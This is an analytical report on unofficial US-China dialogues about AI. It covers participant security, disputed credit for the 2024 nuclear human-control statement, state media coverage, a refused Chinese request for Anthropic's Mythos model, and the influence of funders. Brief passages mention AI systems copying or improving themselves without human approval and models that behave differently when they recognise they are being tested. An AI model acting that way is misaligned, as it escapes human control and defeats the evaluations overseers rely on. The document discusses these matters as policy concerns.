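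Founders Pledge advises conveners to tell participants that the people they meet may have several roles and may report everything to their governments. Someone who attends after hearing this has accepted that others may report on them, but not necessarily the risk of arrest. The participant's family and any colleagues mentioned in conversation have accepted neither risk. Interpreters and junior staff hear the same conversations, so they need the same warning.

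An invitation could state who is paying, who will attend and which governments the convener plans to brief. Participants could then name subjects they don't want to discuss and leave a session without giving a reason. The convener would do better to give warnings about China's security services in person, because a Chinese guest might have to explain written ones at the border.

### Neutral venues and clean phones

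The main precaution against arrest that Founders Pledge suggests is meeting in a third country, where neither government can simply send its police to detain participants. This protects Americans best, provided their research doesn't also require visits to China. It does little for Chinese participants, who have to go home.

A third country may also arrest a traveler at another government's request, as Canada did when Meng was changing planes there. Thailand, where the 2024 talks took place, has extradition treaties with both the United States and China, so a convener should find out whether either government might seek a guest's extradition. Meeting outside China also makes it harder to reach senior officials. The retired American generals could see the head of the army's political department because they went to Beijing, and few people of that rank will travel to Singapore to meet a think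 tank.

Holding meetings in Singapore doesn't keep spies away. Founders Pledge prefers meetings in person partly because video calls are easier to overhear, but someone can hide microphones in the room or carry one in. Rules for devices reduce the damage by leaving little for spyware to steal. Participants can bring a borrowed laptop that holds only the papers for the meeting, leave their phones outside the room, refuse gifts of memory sticks and have the laptop wiped afterwards. These rules don't prevent a spy from remembering conversations or noticing which guests are short of money and may be easier to recruit.

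Borrowed phones also get in the way of one of the benefits donors hope for. Founders Pledge wants participants to exchange phone numbers and become friends so they can reach each other in a crisis, but they can't reach each other on borrowed phones that have gone back to the convener. If they exchange personal numbers instead, an intelligence service that gets hold of one phone can send messages in its owner's name. They could agree to confirm anything important by voice, but AI can now imitate voices well enough that they would also need to ask a question only the friend could answer.

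## What has happened in the AI dialogues since 2019

American and Chinese experts have held unofficial dialogues on AI since at least 2019, so researchers can look for the predicted harms in past meetings. Most of the public information about these meetings comes from participants, who have reasons to remember them favorably, but journalists and officials have also described a few episodes.

### Who has been meeting

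The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run the best-documented series. Several participants described it in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Brookings suggested the dialogue after a forum Tsinghua held in July 2019, and the first round followed in October. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, later led the American team. The two sides had met 11 times by January 2025. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays by the Tsinghua team, count 14 rounds by June 2026.

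Chris Meserole, who helped set up the series, thought some of its most useful work came early, when each side wrote down how it thought AI systems could fail. If American officers think the Chinese army hasn't noticed these dangers, they have an excuse to skip precautions themselves. The memos showed each side that the other understood the dangers without revealing how far the other had progressed, which is the safer kind of information to share in the race models. Meserole believed the memos helped counter arguments for rushing military AI into service, but he gave no example of a decision they changed.

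Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote war games for the dialogue. She kept the scenarios vague about which country had caused an accident, and at in-person meetings the organisers put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides sometimes took turns writing the scenarios, which showed each side what the other feared most.

Differences in terminology also caused trouble. Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that in the separate series of talks that went to Thailand, the Americans would say "system" where the Chinese said "platform", and the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. Brookings and Tsinghua spent years on a glossary for the same reason. They took encouragement from the five established nuclear powers, which had needed ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms.

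The organisation INHR and China's arms control association hold a series of talks on AI and weapons of mass destruction. The Thailand talks may have been part of this series. DefenseScoop did not name who convened them, but participants said the talks' next subject would be generative AI and chemical and biological weapons.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, who publish joint statements. Guest and Williams cite an early one that proposed a joint strategy for reducing the risks. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. These statements show what the scientists were willing to sign, but not what they argued about or whether any official read them.

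AI companies have sent staff to private meetings too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, takes part in a broader Track 1.5 series that began in 2023 and now covers AI. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a separate European channel, summarising four meetings that Tsinghua held with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in 2024 and 2025.

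| Dialogue | Participants | Subject | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua | Security and technology experts, some of them former officials | Military AI | Glossaries, essays and a paper by members of both teams |
| INHR and China's arms control association | Non-officials from both countries | AI and weapons of mass destruction | Very little in public |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior AI scientists | Extreme risks | Joint statements |
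| Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore, 2026 | Anthropic staff and Chinese think-tank experts, among others | Not public | A refused request for an AI model |
| Asia Society series | Chinese officials and think tanks, and American organisations | Political trust, trade and AI | Proposals that state media mention but don't describe |
| Tsinghua and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Chinese and European experts | AI and international security | A summary of four meetings |

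The list is incomplete. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told NPR about several "very substantive" dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, but did not say who ran them.

### Credit for the nuclear statement

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries had never said this together. Shanahan told NPR that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the Brookings series, said the agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary".

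The order of events gives these claims some support, though less than Shanahan and Forrest suggest.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States commits itself to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| 2023 | Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls for a global agreement on this |
| November 2023 | Washington seeks an agreement with China at the Woodside summit and fails to get one |
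| April 2024 | Brookings reports that the American and Chinese experts in its dialogue agree on human control |
| May 2024 | A US official publicly asks China and Russia to match the American pledge |
| September 2024 | China declines to sign a declaration on military AI in Seoul |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima |

Washington needed no persuading because, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out, it had already made the commitment on its own. Beijing refused at Woodside but agreed a year later, and that change needs explaining.

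The case for the dialogues is that Chinese experts accepted the principle before their president did. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* described their common understanding about seven months before Lima. Schneider's first scenarios had already combined AI with nuclear weapons. Lawfare noted after Woodside that the two governments did not seem to have talked to each other much about military AI, so an unofficial dialogue was one of the few places where Chinese experts could have examined the idea with Americans.

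But the dialogue had been running for four years by the time of Woodside, and it hadn't been enough. The experts' agreement didn't prevent the Chinese refusal in Seoul either. On the day of the Lima statement, a reporter brought up that refusal and asked Sullivan what had changed Beijing's position, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Sullivan said the reporter would have to ask Beijing, and did not mention unofficial talks.

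Official diplomacy is the obvious rival explanation. After Woodside, Sullivan continued to discuss the issue with Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so accepting it meant that China would publicly differ from a partner, an obstacle no glossary could have removed. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but says there is "no substitute" for direct contact between governments. However, he was the negotiator, so he has the same reason to stress official work as Shanahan has to stress unofficial work.

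China was also under public pressure. In May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean said the United States would welcome a Chinese pledge like its own (Japan Times, 2024). The agreement may also have required little of China. Before Woodside, a former US official told Breaking Defense (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023) that anything China agreed to would be "low-hanging fruit". Sullivan disputes this, saying there is no low-hanging fruit with Beijing.

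It is also possible that the experts agreed because Beijing's position was already changing. Chinese participants need official permission to attend, and would be unlikely to endorse a principle that their government firmly opposed. By April 2024 the government may have been leaning towards the idea and willing to let its scholars endorse it. In that case the dialogue didn't change China's position, but American officials could still have learned from it that it was worth asking again.

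The Chinese hosts claim less credit for the dialogues than the American participants do. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao recounts the Geneva talks and the Lima statement without crediting unofficial dialogue for either, and calls such dialogue an "important supplementary channel".

On this evidence, the dialogues probably made the agreement somewhat easier, but it is an overstatement to say they made it "only possible". Testimony from a Chinese official who remembered reading the experts' conclusions before Lima would be much stronger evidence than any American participant's account. The importance of the dialogues' contribution also depends on how much the agreement was worth. Sullivan told reporters that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and presented the agreement as a starting point.

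An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks similarly claimed that AI would probably not have been on the leaders' agenda at Woodside without Track 2. That is possible, but Biden had just issued a major order on AI and was already pressing other countries to accept rules for its military use.

### What state media made of the meetings

The Soviet press used Pugwash to present Moscow's policy as the view of the world's scientists. In three articles from 2025 and 2026, Chinese state media made milder use of the AI dialogues.

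The first, in China Daily, covered the public event at which Kahl, Meserole and others described the Brookings series. It reported that the dialogue had produced "a shared glossary" that gave both sides a common framework. This makes the two sides sound closer than they were. Brookings describes two parallel glossaries, one by each team, and the teams deliberately compared their governments' definitions instead of seeking one both could accept. But Kahl had told the audience that the teams worked together to build "a glossary", and Forrest had called it a common one, so the exaggeration didn't start with the newspaper. China Daily also quoted the Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting, who said the aim was to understand "why we define things differently".

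The second article, the Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), was about the Asia Society series. It repeated the state broadcaster's claim that earlier meetings had produced "a range of concrete proposals", but described none of them. It came out on the day of the meeting and said what participants would discuss, so it could hardly have reported any disagreement. A reader would learn mainly that Americans were in Beijing to talk about trust and cooperation. That is useful publicity for the government, though much weaker than the campaign Moscow organised around Pugwash.

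China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered another public event at Brookings. It reported that James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, considered arms control an unsuitable framework for AI at this stage. It also inserted President Xi's call for more cooperation and a figure showing Chinese models only about 3% behind American ones.

The Tsinghua essays come closer to the Pugwash pattern. Their introduction says that they draw on insights from the dialogue, which lends them some of its authority. In one, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, asks Washington to change its mindset and stop treating China only as a rival, but makes no similar request of Beijing. Readers could wrongly assume that the Americans in the dialogue had accepted this view, although Xiao signed the essay and did not say that they had.

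Joint writing gives Brookings and Tsinghua a partial remedy. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson presents work by members of both delegations. A text that both teams have to approve is harder for either government to use, provided it contains something each government would rather not read. The experts' agreement on nuclear weapons met that condition only for Beijing, because it went further than Beijing had yet gone but contained nothing unwelcome to Washington.

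Three articles are a small sample, and two of them covered events that anyone could watch. State media could behave differently when only the participants know what happened.

### A request in Singapore

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted a private dialogue in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff there for access to Mythos, the company's unreleased model for finding flaws in software, and the staff refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about the exchange. US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

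This is the clearest known case of someone trying to obtain a capability through an AI dialogue. The attempt failed, and no one had to judge what a subtle remark might reveal, because the company had already decided to keep the model from the public. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about the leaks that worried Guest and Williams. Someone hoping to learn a training method would more likely ask an innocent-sounding question over dinner than request the whole model.

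The request may have been defensive, since a model that finds flaws in American software can find them in Chinese software too. An unofficial meeting was also a fairly safe place to ask, because the government could deny having done so. If Beijing approved the request, as the American officials believed, it could have been either testing the American response or trying to get ahead.

Whatever its purpose, the exchange gave people in the White House a new reason to distrust such meetings, but diplomacy continued. By 11 May officials were discussing an emergency channel for AI with China. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes these discussions to alarm in both capitals over Mythos.

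### A reassurance that is hard to check

The most consequential claim Americans have heard in the dialogues may be that China isn't racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Ryan Hass, who moderated the 2025 event, had the impression that the Chinese team doubted AGI would come soon, if at all. Dong Ting said many Chinese researchers and companies focused on practical uses instead, and linked this to a tradition that treats intelligence as endless learning from experience.

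If American officials believed this, they would have less reason to rush. Beijing also benefits if they believe it, whether or not it is true. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, described Silicon Valley's suspicion as the fear of "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere".

Evidence from outside the dialogues is mixed. Beijing's instructions to its companies favour practical uses, which most insiders take to show its real intentions, and Sullivan thinks China is less preoccupied with AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, is more doubtful. He says leaders of China's top laboratories complain about their shortage of computing power and fear that they may never catch up. Their fear suggests that they have some interest in the race.

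Both accounts could be right, because a government that can't get enough chips for AGI has a good reason to concentrate on other things. But then the reassurance would last only as long as the shortage. An American who reports it back home after a dialogue should also report what might make it untrue.

### Critics in Washington

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese concern about AI safety is performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". American diplomats also complain that Beijing uses dialogue as a bargaining tool. In 2022, for example, it ended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan.

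Another warning, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, is that China could present itself as the country that is behind and ask for concessions on that basis, as many in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Shanahan, who has taken part in the dialogues, told NPR that China sees itself as an underdog, and was encouraged that Chinese participants now admit they are behind the Americans in some areas. An official who feared this tactic might see that admission as a first step toward asking for concessions.

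Opinion in Congress does not follow party lines. Semafor asked three senators in May 2026 about the plan for official AI talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property and said he would be "very wary". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported it because the two leading countries needed to discuss limits.

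Nearly all of this criticism is about official talks or trusting China in general. The exception is the officials' reaction to the Singapore request. But a critic who thinks trained negotiators will be outmanoeuvred is unlikely to have more confidence in professors, so the complaints apply to unofficial dialogues as well. The complaints are not evidence that any participant has lost a job or an invitation to advise the government.

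Defenders mostly reply that they expect little and watch carefully. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that he understands the cynicism and goes into every meeting with his "eyes wide open". In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch grants that recent engagement with China has produced little except frustration, but argues that the two countries should build channels before the dangers get harder to ignore. Neither reply answers Blumenthal's objection, since a careful participant with low expectations can still give something away. The better answer is to exclude certain people and subjects from the dialogues, though this limits the discussion.

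### "Fearmongering" and containment

Critics in Beijing think the Americans are the ones setting a trap. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that a slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its controls on advanced chips.

The Chinese foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times called the proposal "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

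The language is propagandistic, but the complaint has a factual basis, because the essay did propose to hold China back. A Chinese official who read it accurately could conclude that a slowdown would leave the United States ahead. Sullivan has described the same suspicion from the American side, saying that the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Other governments share some of this worry. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Pakistan told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

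Chinese researchers can distrust American companies without any prompting from the government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu wants everyone to have cheap access to the best AI and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu also complains of having "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would build the same systems anyway. American safety advocates say something similar about racing, but Liu concludes that the most advanced AI should be open to all.

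Some of the disagreement is about the danger itself. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that nobody can stop with the simpler view in Beijing that the state could switch it off, shut down the internet and round up those responsible.

Official Chinese opinion isn't uniformly hostile. *China, US launch AI dialogue* reports that before the Beijing summit of May 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had described AI safety as a challenge both countries share. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, called for more dialogue on AI the day after the foreign ministry's rebuke. The People's Daily was discussing a common danger in general terms, whereas the later attacks targeted a plan that would have kept Chinese companies short of chips.

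The unofficial dialogues have not removed this suspicion, but people speak differently in them. Sacks told NPR that a sense of "shared vulnerability" comes across in the meetings. Experts may be more honest in private. Or the dialogues may attract people who are already worried, and their concern may have little influence on the foreign ministry. The public reaction in September fits the second explanation better, though a ministry's public statements are a poor guide to what it is considering.

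The lesson for conveners is that it matters who presents a proposal. An American from a leading AI company who suggests a slowdown is asking Chinese guests to trust a competitor. The guests would find it easier to discuss a limit that also requires the Americans to give something up, or one proposed by a Chinese scientist.

### What official talks leave for unofficial ones to do

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Americans who attended say the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Others familiar with the talks say China sent political officials who refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its restrictions on chips. Hass blames poor preparation and told Brookings that the meeting was "shambolic" because each side arrived with different expectations. Sun's essay, by contrast,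 calls it a "cautious but meaningful step".

The Geneva talks pose a problem for the argument that unofficial talks prepare the way for official ones. The Brookings dialogue had been running for more than four years, and only weeks earlier it had published suggestions for the agenda, including cyberattacks on hospitals and dams and the use of AI to make dangerous pathogens. The officials still could not agree on what to discuss. Either the advice didn't reach the right people in Beijing, or it reached them and they preferred to discuss chips.

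The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), but the unofficial series continued. If such dialogues are ever a useful substitute for official contact, they are most useful in a gap like this one, although nobody has shown that they improved anything.

Official contact resumed in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an AI dialogue. In late August China rebuked Anthropic and set out its terms for the talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, in a meeting mainly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contained only one sentence on AI. Bessent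 said that the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg reported. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, China's foreign ministry said that the two countries would establish an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and that the dialogue's next exchange was planned for November.

These channels make some unofficial work redundant. A government that can report an AI incident directly has less need for a retired general to pass on the message. An unofficial participant who tries to help could even cause confusion by contradicting the official account. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that official talks show that China's leaders have approved the subject, which no think tank can do. That approval might also help unofficial dialogues by making Chinese experts less nervous about attending.

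Other work becomes more useful because officials now have a forum where they can raise it. An incident channel, for example, needs a definition of an incident. Chan suggests "selective sharing", in which the two sides first exchange limited information, some of it already public, and add more later. Experts could test this on past accidents before the governments have to use it on a new one. The Thailand group has already spent years on how to investigate an accident so that a rival would trust the result.

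The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that official talks begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Sheehan would also have the talks cover models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Officials will need technical help with both subjects, but discussing either can reveal secrets, so the governments may want to choose the experts themselves.

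Sun proposes extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and thinks unofficial dialogues could start by working out what the principle would cover. That looks like a good use of the Brookings series. Dong said that the two teams had examined what each side means by "meaningful human control" and found that the differences came partly from their technical traditions and ideas about security. Two armies could both promise to keep humans in control and still disagree about whether an officer with ten seconds to cancel a machine's attack is in control.

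### What closed meetings hide

Nobody outside the dialogues knows how many have failed. Meserole said the Brookings team published nothing about its meetings for the first few years, which reduced the pressure on participants and helped them trust one another. But if the series had collapsed in 2021, the public might never have heard of it. Other dialogues may have collapsed unnoticed, in which case the survivors make unofficial diplomacy look more dependable than it is.

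In a hypothetical case, conveners start twelve AI dialogues in 2019. Four last and produce something worth announcing, five stop because nobody comes back, and three end after a participant says something damaging. A researcher in 2026 would find four successful dialogues and no evidence of harm.

Participants in the surviving dialogues are also selective in what they disclose about them. Hass admits that at some meetings it felt as if "no progress is being made", but doesn't say which ones or why. Xiao said at the 2025 event that tension between the countries had limited what the dialogue achieved, but gave no example. The participants who spoke to DefenseScoop did so before their trip to Thailand, on condition that the article appeared afterwards, and it covers the plan in much more detail than the result.

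Secrecy can hide benefits too. If an expert had privately warned an official about a dangerous misunderstanding, neither would have much reason to announce it. But people announce successes more readily than leaks, so the public record probably makes the dialogues look better than they were.

The Singapore request became public because officials alarmed by it talked to a newspaper. Otherwise, a later report might have described the meeting as a useful exchange of views between an American company and Chinese experts. Conveners could partly correct such gaps in the public record, without breaking anyone's confidence, by publishing the dates of cancelled rounds and the subjects they tried and abandoned.

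## What the money changes, and how a funder can decide

A convener who publishes a list of cancelled rounds and abandoned subjects may find it harder to raise money for the next meeting. Donors can change that by rewarding conveners who publish such lists. Their funding choices also affect who attends, whether critics trust the result and how many dialogues compete for the same few experts.

### Who pays, and how much

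Founders Pledge estimates that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, including rooms for a week and briefings before and after. At that price, the 14 rounds that Brookings and Tsinghua had held by June 2026 would have cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million in all, though those held by video during the pandemic were probably cheaper.

Philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial dialogues involving the United States, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*. Founders Pledge uses this figure to argue that the field needs more money, but published grants are consistent with it. The table draws on Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* and a list from Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025), a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment.

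| Donor and year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, 2025 | INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI and on AI and biosecurity |
| Founders Pledge, 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning US-China talks on AGI and superintelligence |
| Founders Pledge, 2025 | Brookings and Hoover | $50,000 | Briefing US officials on their AI dialogues |
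| Founders Pledge, 2025 | Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US-China-Russia talks on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks |
| Founders Pledge, 2025 | Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | AI talks among the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Packard, 2025 | Safe AI Forum | $300,000 | International Dialogues on AI Safety |
| Packard, 2026 | Safe AI Forum | $150,000 | The same dialogues |
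| Carnegie Corporation, 2025 | Atlantic Council | $300,000 over 18 months | US-China talks on high technology |
| Carnegie Corporation, 2025 | German Marshall Fund | $400,000 over two years | US-China talks on Taiwan |

The 2025 grants in the table add up to about $1.3 million. This total counts the Carnegie grants at their yearly rate and leaves out the Center for a New American Security's dialogue, which includes no Chinese experts.

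Other donors support the same small group of think tanks. Brookings says the Berggruen Institute and Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation have paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua series. Donors coordinated by Founders Pledge gave the Carnegie Endowment $300,000 for work that included dialogues on extreme risks from AI.

More recent grants suggest that donors' attention may be moving away from dialogues on AI, though two lists of grants are too few to establish a trend. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth more than $1 million, mostly for testing AI models, and none for a dialogue. In June the Andrew Carnegie Foundation (2026), formerly the Carnegie Corporation, approved $1.5 million for unofficial talks about migration and conflict, but listed no dialogue on AI or with China.

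Government support has also become less dependable. In 2025 the Trump administration took over the US Institute of Peace, a federally funded body that had supported and studied unofficial dialogues, and dismissed most of its staff. Conveners who lose public money will depend more on a few foundations.

### What a donor can distort

In a field this small, one donor can help decide who counts as an expert. Founders Pledge hopes that people who attend dialogues will later fill government jobs, but it also warns that dialogues can raise one group of experts above the rest. Its own way of working adds to that danger, because when it thinks a project should exist, it finds a team, helps design the agenda and provides the first money. It did this for the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, which the US National Academy of Sciences hosts and other donors now also support. Perhaps nobody else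 would have started it. But if several donors rely on the same few advisers, an expert whom those advisers overlook could miss every dialogue for years, and officials might then pass over that person for lacking experience with China.

A donor's reputation can also discredit a meeting. The China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) helped to pay for the retired generals' talks. Eisenman (2021) describes CUSEF as controlled by the Chinese Communist Party and reports that it supplied more than 85% of the operating budget of the George H.W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations. CUSEF has consistently denied any connection to the Chinese government and says that private donors support it (Jamestown Foundation, *The China-U.S. Exchange Foundation and United Front Lobbying Laundering in American Politics*). *America's Top Retired Generals Participated In Secret Beijing Conference*, a partisan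 article by Winters, attacked former American commanders for attending a dialogue that CUSEF supported. The article is no evidence that the dialogue did harm, but CUSEF's money made the dialogue easier to attack.

Founders Pledge would prefer donors from neutral countries with no stake in the outcome. Such donors are hard to find, as Minderoo shows. It is based in Australia, an American ally, and more than half of its A$7.0 billion endowment is in shares of Forrest's iron-ore company, Fortescue, according to the Minderoo Foundation's *Financial Report 2024/2025*. Rauso, in *Andrew and Nicola Forrest's huge windfall as Fortescue ups payout*, reports that Chinese customers account for 89% of Fortescue's earnings and that the company has borrowed from Chinese banks as part of an effort to win Beijing's favour. A suspicious official in Washington or Beijing could find something to object to,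 although nobody has shown that these ties affected the talks.

Money from someone who owns part of an AI company would be harder to defend. Chinese critics already suspected that Anthropic's proposed slowdown was meant to preserve America's lead. They would have better grounds for suspicion if the person paying for the meeting stood to profit from that lead. Founders Pledge says that some of the largest donors are too closely associated with specific actors, and presents its independence as an advantage. But its money comes from entrepreneurs, so conveners should ask about those entrepreneurs' investments too.

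Dependence on a donor also affects what conveners say afterwards. At the public event in January 2025, Colin Kahl said that the Brookings dialogue "would not be possible" without Minderoo. He also reminded the audience that Brookings was independent. He then introduced Forrest, who credited the dialogue's glossary with the Biden-Xi nuclear agreement and promoted Minderoo's slogan, "no harm to citizens". Anyone on the panel would have found it awkward to reply that official diplomacy had probably mattered more.

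A convener who needs a new grant every year has to report something, and attendance is easy to count. CUSEF's *Our Impact* reports that 4,293 scholars and researchers have attended its dialogues, forums and roundtables. That number would keep rising even if the meetings were making both governments more suspicious. Founders Pledge says more about the purpose of each dialogue it funds, but its report for 2025 mostly describes what the grants paid for and includes little about what changed as a result.

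### More dialogues and better hotels

Extra money could make the field worse if it pays for more meetings than suitable guests can fill. Suppose thirty Chinese experts understand AI, have influence with officials and can get permission for one foreign trip a year. Three dialogues with ten Chinese places each would use up the whole group. A fourth would have to take people from the other three or invite less suitable guests. Some duplication is useful, because one dialogue can continue if a government closes another. Founders Pledge leaves open how many dialogues would be too many. The question matters because its fund held about $7.5 million in December 2025, nearly twice its highest estimate of what the whole field receives in a year. The fund also supports other kinds of work, so only part of that money will go to dialogues.

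Founders Pledge also defends spending on business-class flights, good hotels and drinks, because senior people may expect them and the best conversations may happen at the bar. It concludes that a cheaper dialogue isn't necessarily better value, provided that expensive dialogues have more influence. Its evidence for the value of informal time comes from interviews with organisers and participants, who benefit from this spending.

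Prestigious guests may benefit the host more than they benefit policy. The Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* reports that the director of a Chinese think tank told an American analyst that a university's party secretary had paid the director a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars for bringing a distinguished foreign delegation to China. A donor can ask what each expense is for. A comfortable flight makes sense for a 75-year-old former minister who has to work the next morning. A fee for a Chinese engineer is riskier, because officials at home could see it as payment for information.

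### Which remedies exist

Donors and conveners already use several precautions against these problems, but two of the most important remain proposals.

| Remedy | Status | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several donors | In use: Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute both funded the Brookings-Tsinghua series | The donors may share advisers or interests |
| Refusing suspect money | In use: the Carnegie Endowment ended its relationship with CUSEF | Money can arrive through an intermediary |
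| Conservatives as well as liberals | In use: Founders Pledge paid for Hoover to hold briefings with Brookings | Organisers may favour ideas that the current administration likes |
| Multi-year grants | In use: Carnegie Corporation grants often last two or three years | A donor may have to keep paying for a bad dialogue |
| Coordination between donors | Recently begun | A convener whom the group rejects has few other places to ask |
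| Conditions on later payments | Proposed | The wrong condition rewards exaggeration |
| Outside evaluation | Proposed | The evaluator needs access to private discussions |

Checks on donors work only if someone is willing to give up the money. William Burns told senators he ended the Carnegie Endowment's relationship with CUSEF soon after becoming the Endowment's president, because he shared their concern about Chinese influence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden CIA pick pushes back on concerns about Carnegie Endowment's China connections*. The Endowment had received between $100,000 and $249,999 from CUSEF. A convener with one donor and a payroll to meet would find that decision much harder. American think tanks have a norm of rejecting money from anyone who interferes with their research, but the Hoover Institution notes that some have broken it.

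Coordination could reduce duplication, and Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* says the organization's grants have helped set up ways to find overlaps and gaps between dialogues. Founders Pledge also co-founded a consortium on nuclear risks, which received nearly 500 applications in its first round and chose 12. Pooling money reduces each donor's influence over a project but amplifies any opinion the donors share.

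Founders Pledge has asked how a donor can promise several years of money and still hold a convener to account, but it has not yet answered. A donor could make later payments depend on conditions that the convener can meet honestly, such as holding the promised briefings, disclosing cancelled sessions and reporting a suspected leak within a week. This would be better than tying payments to signs of success, because a donor who pays for the second year only if the participants agree on a joint statement will probably get one, even if it has no substance.

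An outside evaluator could then check whether the meetings had achieved anything. The evaluator would promise confidentiality, compare the notes with what was already public, and interview officials who received briefings. People who had stopped attending would be especially useful to interview, since a convener seeking renewed funding is unlikely to quote them. The donor should pay the evaluator separately and agree in advance to publish a summary, even if the findings are unfavorable.

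### When one safeguard weakens another

An evaluation of this kind would make participants slightly less sure that their words will stay private. The Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy has partly addressed this concern. Its October 2025 discussions in Beijing were off the record, but the conveners published the names of both delegations along with their recommendations, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Outsiders can therefore see who was involved but not who said what. This wouldn't protect a participant who could lose a job for attending. Donors also keep some information private, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* allows recipients to be left out for confidentiality.

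A dialogue's closeness to government conflicts with its independence. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* points out that private money let the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue operate independently of official relations. But Founders Pledge won't recommend a dialogue that has no route to policymakers, and it wants the talks that the Institute for Security and Technology is planning to "resonate with the current U.S. administration". That may help the talks reach officials but also tie the talks to one administration, even though Founders Pledge values dialogues partly because they can outlast a change of president.

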